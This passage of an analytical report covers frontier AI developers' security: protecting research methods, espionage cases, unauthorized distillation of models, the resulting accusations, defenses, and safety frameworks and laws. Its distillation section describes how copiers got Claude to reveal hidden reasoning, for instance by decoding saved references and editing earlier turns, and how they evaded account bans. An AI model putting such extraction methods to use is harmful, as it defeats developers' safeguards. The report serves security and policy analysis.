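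When the team writes up the recipe, ISL3 requires it to label and watermark the document and track who opens it. ISL3 also restricts copying through the clipboard, which might have stopped Ding from pasting files into Notes. At ISL4, the developer can plant errors in documents (canary traps). If each reader gets a different error, the developer can use the error in a leaked copy to tell whose copy it was.

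Employees will ask about a method in chat long before the document describing it is finished. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. ISL2 requires encrypted channels and forbids sending sensitive methods over insecure ones. ISL3 adds software to detect secrets leaving the company, though detection will be difficult when someone has described a method in their own words.

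Outsiders could learn the recipe by seeing a whiteboard or overhearing a meeting. ISL3 calls for blocking the view through windows, and ISL4 for soundproofing rooms and banning outside devices from them. Even silent video can reveal speech, which researchers recovered in a 2014 experiment cited by RAND by filming a bag of chips as the sound made it vibrate. A casual conversation at a conference is an easier way to learn the recipe, and the main defense is training staff to recognize when someone is trying to get information from them.

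When an employee leaves for a competitor, the developer can collect the laptop, check recent downloads and remind the employee of a confidentiality agreement, but it can't take back what the employee remembers. Dividing research into compartments limits this loss because someone who worked in only one compartment knows fewer of the developer's methods, but the compartments have to be in place before the employee learns the others.

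### OpenAI's tightening in 2025

In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened internal secrecy. OpenAI had begun doing so in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025.

While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office. Staff called this new system "tenting." The company also vetted staff more thoroughly, kept much of its proprietary technology on computers isolated from other networks, and required a fingerprint scan to enter some rooms. Systems could connect to the internet only with explicit approval.

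Tents resemble the compartments of ISL3, while fingerprint scans and isolated networks appear at ISL4. The *Financial Times* described only a handful of OpenAI's measures, which isn't enough to place the company at either level. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its models, which tents would not have prevented. They would help more against someone like Ding, and against gossip. Anthropic also plans to move research into restricted computer clusters.

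### What compartments cost

Splitting up knowledge slows research, because useful ideas often come from someone in another team. If 200 researchers can all talk freely, they form 19,900 possible pairs. If their employer divides them into ten compartments of 20, each person knows about a tenth of the secrets, but only 1,900 pairs, also about a tenth, can still talk freely. The real loss is smaller if the boundaries follow existing teams, where most conversations happen anyway. It is larger for people who must combine ideas from several areas, which RAND notes AI researchers often have to do. ISL5 would forbid them to work in two top compartments.

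Dividing research into compartments can keep safety staff from information they need. Knowing what a model's training rewarded helps them find out whether it learned to deceive its testers, and a test of the finished model may not reveal what was rewarded. A safety team outside the compartment would have to rely on what the training team chose to tell it. The developer could admit a few safety researchers to every compartment, but each of them would then be a valuable target for spies. This would still be the better choice for a developer that takes testing seriously, because admitting a few well-vetted people adds far less risk than admitting a whole research department.

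Secrecy can also make it harder for employees to warn others about problems. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, which matters more as developers compartmentalize information and fewer people can see a problem. Some research methods make models safer, so a developer that keeps all its methods secret may leave its rivals with more dangerous models.

Vetting risks casting suspicion on people because of their nationality. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program to combat economic espionage. It prosecuted several academics of Chinese origin over undisclosed ties to China, and many of those cases failed. The department ended the program after critics said it treated people as suspects because of their ancestry.

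Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them from a rival country, and that one in 200 of this group would steal, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. Excluding the whole group would keep out one thief and 199 honest researchers, some of whom might go to work for the rival. An expected 0.8 thieves would remain among the other 800. Monitoring what people do with files would cover both groups, and might have caught Ding, whose uploads were already in the logs.

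### Papers and job changes

The theft of research methods may matter little, because most progress at the frontier spreads without espionage. Eight Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and all of them later left the company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where many developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining competitors. China's commerce ministry says its achievements in AI have "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but RAND also attributes DeepSeek's success at least partly to better methods, and DeepSeek published many of its own methods.

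The Ding case fits this view fairly well, because it proves a theft but there is no public evidence that the files helped anyone train a frontier model. Independent discovery also limits what espionage can add. RAND thinks some methods give an advantage for only weeks before others find them, though some could stay valuable for years.

Published methods are available to everyone, so a developer's lead depends on what it hasn't published. A rival can get unpublished methods only by rediscovering them, hiring someone who knows them or stealing them. The public record covers espionage less fully than papers and job changes, because those involved hide it.

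Some employees also steal files when they change jobs. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car program, downloaded thousands of files before leaving for a venture that Uber soon bought. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, and the judge called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen," according to the Justice Department. Instead of breaking into a network, a state could pay a researcher to change jobs.

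Most methods probably spread between American developers through staff moves and papers, since people change employers easily there. Espionage may matter more between the United States and China, because fewer researchers move directly between the two countries' leading developers. Chinese companies also have fewer chips, so they benefit more from methods that save computing power. How much they have gained through espionage is unknown.

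### What leaked methods do to a lead

RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a lead depends on methods. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year, for a combined growth of about 15-fold. If a rival is a year behind in both and then obtains all the leader's methods, it is still behind by a factor of five in computing power. At 15-fold annual growth, closing that gap takes ln 5 / ln 15 of a year, so the leak cuts the leader's lead from 12 months to about seven. If the rival already had as many chips as the leader, the whole lead would disappear once it had trained a new model.

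No real leak would transfer every method, and a rival would need time to make the leaked ones work on its own machines. But departing staff and overheard conversations can leak methods steadily enough to keep a developer's lead short for years.

A developer with a shorter lead loses more by waiting, even if its weights are safe. In the earlier example, a developer with well-protected weights could test for 3.9 months, which left an accident risk of 2.8%. If leaked methods help competitors enough to triple the other losses from delay, from 1 to 3 per month, testing falls to about 2.2 months and the risk rises to 6.8%. These loss figures are again invented. A developer that spends heavily on securing its weights but little on securing its methods may therefore gain less time for testing than it expects.

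Fear of losing methods can also be a reason to delay deployment. Releasing a model shows competitors what is possible and sometimes how the model works. RAND cites reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. A developer with a new idea like this can protect it longer by keeping the model internal, and can still use the model to speed up its own research.

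## Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can copy much of what a model does without breaking into the developer's systems. It opens accounts, asks the model a great many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and mostly harmless. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. Distillation is unauthorized when the provider forbids it, and American developers have long forbidden customers to build competing models this way.

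The defenses in the previous sections don't prevent unauthorized distillation. The rival never accesses the weights, and the developer can't cap outbound data tightly enough to block the model's answers, because customers are paying for them.

### How it works

In the original distillation technique, from 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a rival can't do this through a public interface because the interface doesn't reveal enough. If the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 60%, a customer sees only the word it picked. An estimate of that probability from 100 repeated requests would typically be off by about five percentage points. Rivals therefore train the student on the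 text of the teacher's answers, much as developers train models on text from the web.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists four ways to use a teacher:

- It can write new problems and answers for the student to learn from.
- It can write out its reasoning step by step (its chain of thought), which the student learns to imitate.
- It can find errors and duplicates in training data that the rival already has.
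- It can grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

The reasoning is probably the most valuable part of a model's output for someone trying to copy the model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning. Many American developers now hide it for that reason.

### What the student learns

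*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on R1's answers. A model's "active" weights are those it uses for each token.

| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition math) | MATH (easier math) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
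| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on the easier math but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Distillation works best for a narrow skill the rival has picked in advance. It works less well for broad factual knowledge, which small models have little room to store. It also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A student can outperform its teacher if its developer trains it well after distillation. Lambert thinks an early version of Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well.

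A distiller has to supply a base model, chips and months of training, and gets an imitation of only the abilities that their questions brought out. Someone who steals the weights gets the model itself, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, and can run it as soon as the hardware is ready.

An imitation may be less safe than a stolen model, which keeps its trained refusals until the thief removes them. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no data for this, but it is plausible because better reasoning helps in almost every subject.

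### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, shortly after R1 came out. In a February 2026 letter to a House committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had found ways around its access restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim in the same letter that Chinese companies had moved on from extracting chains of thought to longer pipelines that also clean data and train on preferences.

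Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report named seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
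| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The periods differ, so the table doesn't rank the companies. Some of the exchanges may also never have become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. They may have done this partly to get good questions, which Lambert says are often harder to find than answers.

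Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other records. Some records from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff, and MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Anthropic is well placed to know who uses its service, and OpenAI and Google have described similar activity. But Anthropic hasn't published the account records, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. There is good evidence that Chinese developers collected Claude's answers on a very large scale, but the evidence that any particular company did so is somewhat weaker.

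In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies, called distillation the core of those companies' strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some of the details look careless. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train its V3 and R1 models, but R1 was released months before either of them. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

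They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a lot of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, repeating a White House accusation from July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests K3 learned from text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently a failed attempt by Zhipu. The claim about Fable is therefore doubtful, though Moonshot probably did train on older Claude models.

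### The replies

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. In July it insisted that China's AI industry had made its progress independently, while Moonshot had issued no statement (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers outside the government also complained that the White House had offered no evidence about K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

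In 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its training data from the web would have included some AI-generated text.

The Chinese commerce ministry answered the September advisory within a day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* adds that the ministry accused American companies of having "extensively distilled Chinese models."

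The ministry has a point about double standards. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for anyone to use, and the American agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique. The agencies object to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry's reported remarks don't address.

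### How much the copying helped

CNAS argues that distillation lets Chinese developers get around both the security protecting American model weights and the limits on chip exports. To show the scale of distillation, it cites Lambert's estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totaled 150–400 billion tokens. CNAS puts the data used to fine-tune R1 at 6.4 billion tokens and says that even a third of Lambert's estimate would exceed this by "orders of magnitude." A third would be 50–133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 data, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

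Dividing the total by three is also misleading. Lambert assumed 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange and counted only Moonshot and MiniMax. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came to 1.5–3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. He expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That judgment is now out of date. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, which would come to at least 120 billion tokens at the same rate, although some of those exchanges were only relayed to customers.

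Token counts don't measure how much the models improved. Epoch AI made perhaps the best independent estimate, though it calls its evidence weak. It guesses that distillation could let a developer match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less computing power. Many Chinese developers have about ten times less computing power than their American rivals, so a saving of that size would narrow the gap but not close it.

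At the 15-fold annual growth given in the previous section, a tenfold disadvantage amounts to ln 10 / ln 15 of a year, or about ten months. If distillation makes up for a factor of four, which is only one reading of "several," the remaining factor of 2.5 amounts to about four months. This fits Amodei's view, in a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

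Others think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's answers gives a new reasoning model a very good start, but argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without it. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because developers now get more of a model's final ability from reinforcement learning. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and researchers can't reliably predict which model will be.

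CNAS replies that competitive companies would not go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help them. This is a fair argument that it helps, but not that it helps a lot. Fraudulent accounts are so cheap compared with data centers that even a small benefit could justify them. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be a result of distillation or of what their developers chose to work on.

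### R1 and OpenAI's releases

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. About a week later, Altman called it impressive, said a new competitor was invigorating, and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." In the following days, it became public that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models. Lambert recounts that OpenAI believed DeepSeek had tricked its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI later sped up its efforts to tighten internal secrecy.

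This is a rare case of a developer openly saying that a rival had made it hurry. But Altman cited the rival's competition, not copying, and did not say that OpenAI would test less. Ordinary competition can explain the short testing of o3 that spring as well as copying can.

If copying helped DeepSeek catch up, it shortened OpenAI's lead and so added to the pressure to deploy early. But a developer that fears its model will be copied can't protect it from distillation by deploying early, because distillation starts when customers get access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

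### A reason to hold a model back

Fear of distillation can therefore make a developer wait. In the earlier worked example, a month of testing cost *c* + *hL*, which came to 5 with weak security. Suppose copying costs the developer *m* for each month that the model is public. A month's wait avoids that loss, so the cost of waiting falls to *c* + *hL* − *m*. If *m* is 2, the best testing time rises from 1.4 to 2.4 months and the remaining accident risk falls from 10% to 6%. But rivals that have already copied earlier models also compete harder, which raises *c*. If they raise it by 2, the two effects cancel out. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the example.)

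In 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, and OpenAI has a similar program for trusted security specialists. Meserole says both are meant to help defenders find and fix software flaws, so the companies seem to have restricted access more out of fear of misuse than fear of copying. The restrictions apparently prevented copying as well. Anthropic said in September that it had not observed any attempt to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, although it can only report the attempts it detects.

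Anthropic released Fable to the public with stronger safeguards against hacking requests. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to copying the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. Protecting one model may therefore just lead copiers to target another, possibly a competitor's.

The US government went further and put export controls on Mythos and Fable, which it has since lifted. Lawfare argues that the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only by preventing everyone from using the models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a lasting restriction would be a temporary setback, and mostly for independent Chinese developers, because large companies have plenty of their own data.

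Lambert doubted in February that any leading developer would soon stop selling access to its models, and the return of Fable suggests he was right. Developers seem to value sales more than they fear copying, except with a few models that are dangerous for other reasons. When fear of copying does delay a release, the developer has more time to test the model before the public gets it, but not before its own staff start using it.

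### Defenses

A developer can check who its customers are. Anthropic requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail. Chinese customers get around these checks through "transfer stations," services that resell access using false identities and stolen payment cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. CNAS found a reseller that lists bans as an ordinary business expense.

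Patterns of use are harder to disguise than single requests. One request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts do not. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the September advisory, such as accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. Resellers make these signs harder to spot by mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

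Developers can also limit what they reveal. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning and returns a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then made wider use of the few that worked. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest users. Lambert notes that some early research on reasoning relied on Google's Gemini models, before Google hid their reasoning.

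The American agencies recommend quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, or answers from a weaker model. This could easily harm honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but also flags 1% of honest customers. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. The advisory also says that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect, partly to notice such countermeasures.

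A campaign that spreads its requests over several developers and clouds may look small to each of them. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. When CNAS published its report in June, the forum had six members, and xAI, which makes Grok, was not among them. Cloud companies that sell access to the models may see more than the developers do, but Amazon, for example, promises customers that it will not show their questions and answers to the developers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may legally share account details and coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, and to impose sanctions on the resellers.

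These measures do little to prevent copying from the chat logs of real users. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of real users' conversations with Claude through other companies' apps and routing services. MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. These users have ordinary reasons for their questions, so their behavior doesn't reveal the copying, and a developer that made their answers worse would be harming its own customers. The developer can cut off a reseller once it finds one, but it can't recover logs that have already been sold.

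## What safety frameworks and laws require

A developer pays the whole cost of protecting its weights but bears only part of the harm if someone steals them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong security costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer $300 million and the rest of the world $3 billion, the security saves everyone else an average of $540 million a year but saves the developer only $54 million, so the developer would lose money by buying it.

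When one developer improves its security, everyone else may benefit much less if a rival with a similar model is poorly protected. Suppose two developers each face a 20% chance of theft, independent of each other. A thief who tries both has a 36% chance of getting at least one model. If one developer cuts its risk to 2%, the thief's chance falls only to about 22%, but if both do, it falls to 4%. A thief who tries only the easier target has a 20% chance of success until both developers improve.

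A developer's own security does not fully protect its lead, because a thief who steals a model from a rival one month behind is then about one month behind too. This is part of what Aschenbrenner called a tragedy of the commons, and it is the usual argument for rules that apply to all developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign in 2026 that the US government would compel action, and found that companies had strong incentives to do little more than they already did.

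### What developers promise

Most existing rules are ones that developers wrote for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks mostly consist of if-then rules: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer applies certain protections. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 framework with the 2025 versions from four other developers.

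| Developer | What triggers which security | Attackers covered | Internal models | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known biological or chemical weapons: its current "ASL-3" protections. Novel weapons or automated research: no fixed level for itself, about SL4 recommended for the industry | ASL-3: most attackers, but not the most capable states or some insiders | Yes | Yes, for SL4 and for promises to delay |
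| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement: a list of controls. "Critical" ability: stricter controls, not yet specified | No named class | Yes at Critical; readings of High differ | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons or hacking: about SL2. Much faster AI research: SL3. Fully automated AI research: SL4 | Those of the RAND level | Yes, including reviews of large internal deployments that speed up AI research | Yes, adoption may depend on others doing the same |
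| Meta | High or critical risk from hacking or from biological or chemical weapons: access for a small team only, with protection against theft | No named class | Yes | Partly; "critical" means a danger that its model would uniquely enable |
| xAI | No trigger; one standard for important model information | Motivated thieves without state backing | Yes | No explicit condition |

OpenAI's framework is hard to interpret for models awaiting release, which matter most for early deployment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* interprets it as requiring extra protection for internal models only once they reach Critical capability or OpenAI expects them to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, interprets it as requiring security controls for any model with High capability, whether or not it is released, with only the safeguards against misuse depending on external release.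 Under either interpretation, a developer has to test an internal model to know which rule applies, and some internal models may never go through those tests.

The Critical rule has already had an effect. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and that it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened them, and was preparing a new version of the framework. The break-in at Hugging Face happened only weeks earlier, so it's hard to say how much of this the rule caused.

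Several of these promises depend on one another. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that may let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system, as competition to deploy quickly increased. One careless release by another developer could let OpenAI relax its requirements, which could give Google DeepMind a reason to relax its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time.

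One assessment scored each developer's safety framework on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria cover risk management in general, and a young industry would probably score badly against aviation's standards whatever it did. But a company that adopted the best practices of each of its peers would score 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to technical limits.

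### The dispute over ASL-3

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its security measures aim to protect the model's weights from most attackers. In October 2024, the company described the controls it planned (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason and getting approval. Decoy files of fake weights would reveal intruders, and specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices.

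On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

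Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains the reasoning behind ASL-3, which addresses the danger of large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, than through theft. It also thought that the few employees who could steal the model did not change the risk much.

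The first point is plausible, but the second is weak. If one employee posts the weights online, anyone can download a copy, as the Llama leak showed, and the trained refusals are easy to remove. The number of possible leakers affects how likely a leak is, but not how many people could use the model afterwards.

The standard's treatment of partners caused a longer argument. Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by large cloud companies, some of which also compete with it. A critic argued in an online discussion that hundreds of people at those companies, or perhaps only tens, had the opportunity and motive to take the weights. If they counted as sophisticated insiders, the standard did not cover them, and few readers of the policy would have guessed that.

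An Anthropic employee replied that their personal impression, not an official ruling, was that the standard does cover partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights. The employee believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, and added that leaving an attacker out of the standard doesn't mean the company would consider a theft by that attacker unimportant. The critic accepted that someone may be allowed to use the weights without being allowed to move them, but still doubted that Anthropic could keep out a cloud company's data center managers and executives.

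So the two sides disagreed less about the text than about how well Anthropic's controls work inside other companies' buildings. Outsiders can't check this. The cheap physical attacks on confidential computing support the critic's view. Guards, cameras and locked racks might prevent such attacks, but they belong to the cloud company.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that on the day Anthropic began the limited release of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, an unauthorized group reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The incident showed that partners' access is a weakness, though nobody is known to have taken any weights.

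Anthropic also dropped a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time the company reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Claude Opus 4 came out without those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did say which capabilities would require ASL-4.

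### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Such a promise gives a developer that fears theft a reason to delay deployment if its security is poor. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on February 24, dropped the promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

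Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for the most dangerous models. For models that could help a well-funded team develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. For models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4, plus controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing a model. For its own models of this kind, it plans ambitious security research projects, complete records of important development work, and AI systems that search those records for signs of trouble.

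Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also cited RAND's 2024 finding that SL5 was not yet possible.

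The arithmetic at the start of this section partly supports this argument, because one developer's extra security does little if a thief can steal from another. But it is a better argument for a conditional promise than for no promise. Anthropic retains two such promises. If it has a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

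Neither condition fits the race Amodei describes, in which American developers are a few months apart and some are probably less careful than others, so Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it has since done so voluntarily.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. The new policy mostly calls for strong arguments that a model is safe, and thezvi objects that Anthropic itself will "decide what is a good argument."

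The rewrite did give outsiders more information about internal models. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. If a report on its most capable models leaves out important information, Anthropic must show that information to at least one outside reviewer, who can publish criticism but can't order a delay.

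These differences may already matter. In a stock market filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic treated its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. Anthropic advises the industry that a developer in that position should have security close to SL4, but its plan for itself requires less, and the goals in its published roadmap are not hard commitments.

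Anthropic postponed one of those goals to free staff for more immediate security improvements. A first study of how its research would run on isolated networks was due by May 15, 2026, but Anthropic moved the date to September 30, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments, but not the physical protections it had also planned, and it expected to run some models in isolation soon. Its broader program of security improvements has a target date of July 2027.

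### What the law requires

Laws can bind a developer regardless of what its rivals promise, but existing laws mostly let the developer choose its own level of security. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Security duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, presumed to be those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Code signatories name the attackers they aim to stop and adopt suitable measures | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
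| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights | The state attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue limit | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
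| US export rule of January 2025, withdrawn | Anyone exporting closed weights of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Get a license or qualify for an exception, with security conditions for some foreign data centers | The Commerce Department | Under export law, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful violations |

The European rules are the most specific. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must keep a record of every device that holds model weights, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of people with access to them, and have outsiders test its defenses. It must plan for thieves without state backing and for insiders, with no automatic exception for sophisticated insiders. But it still chooses its own security goal, and the code doesn't require SL4. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that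 doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

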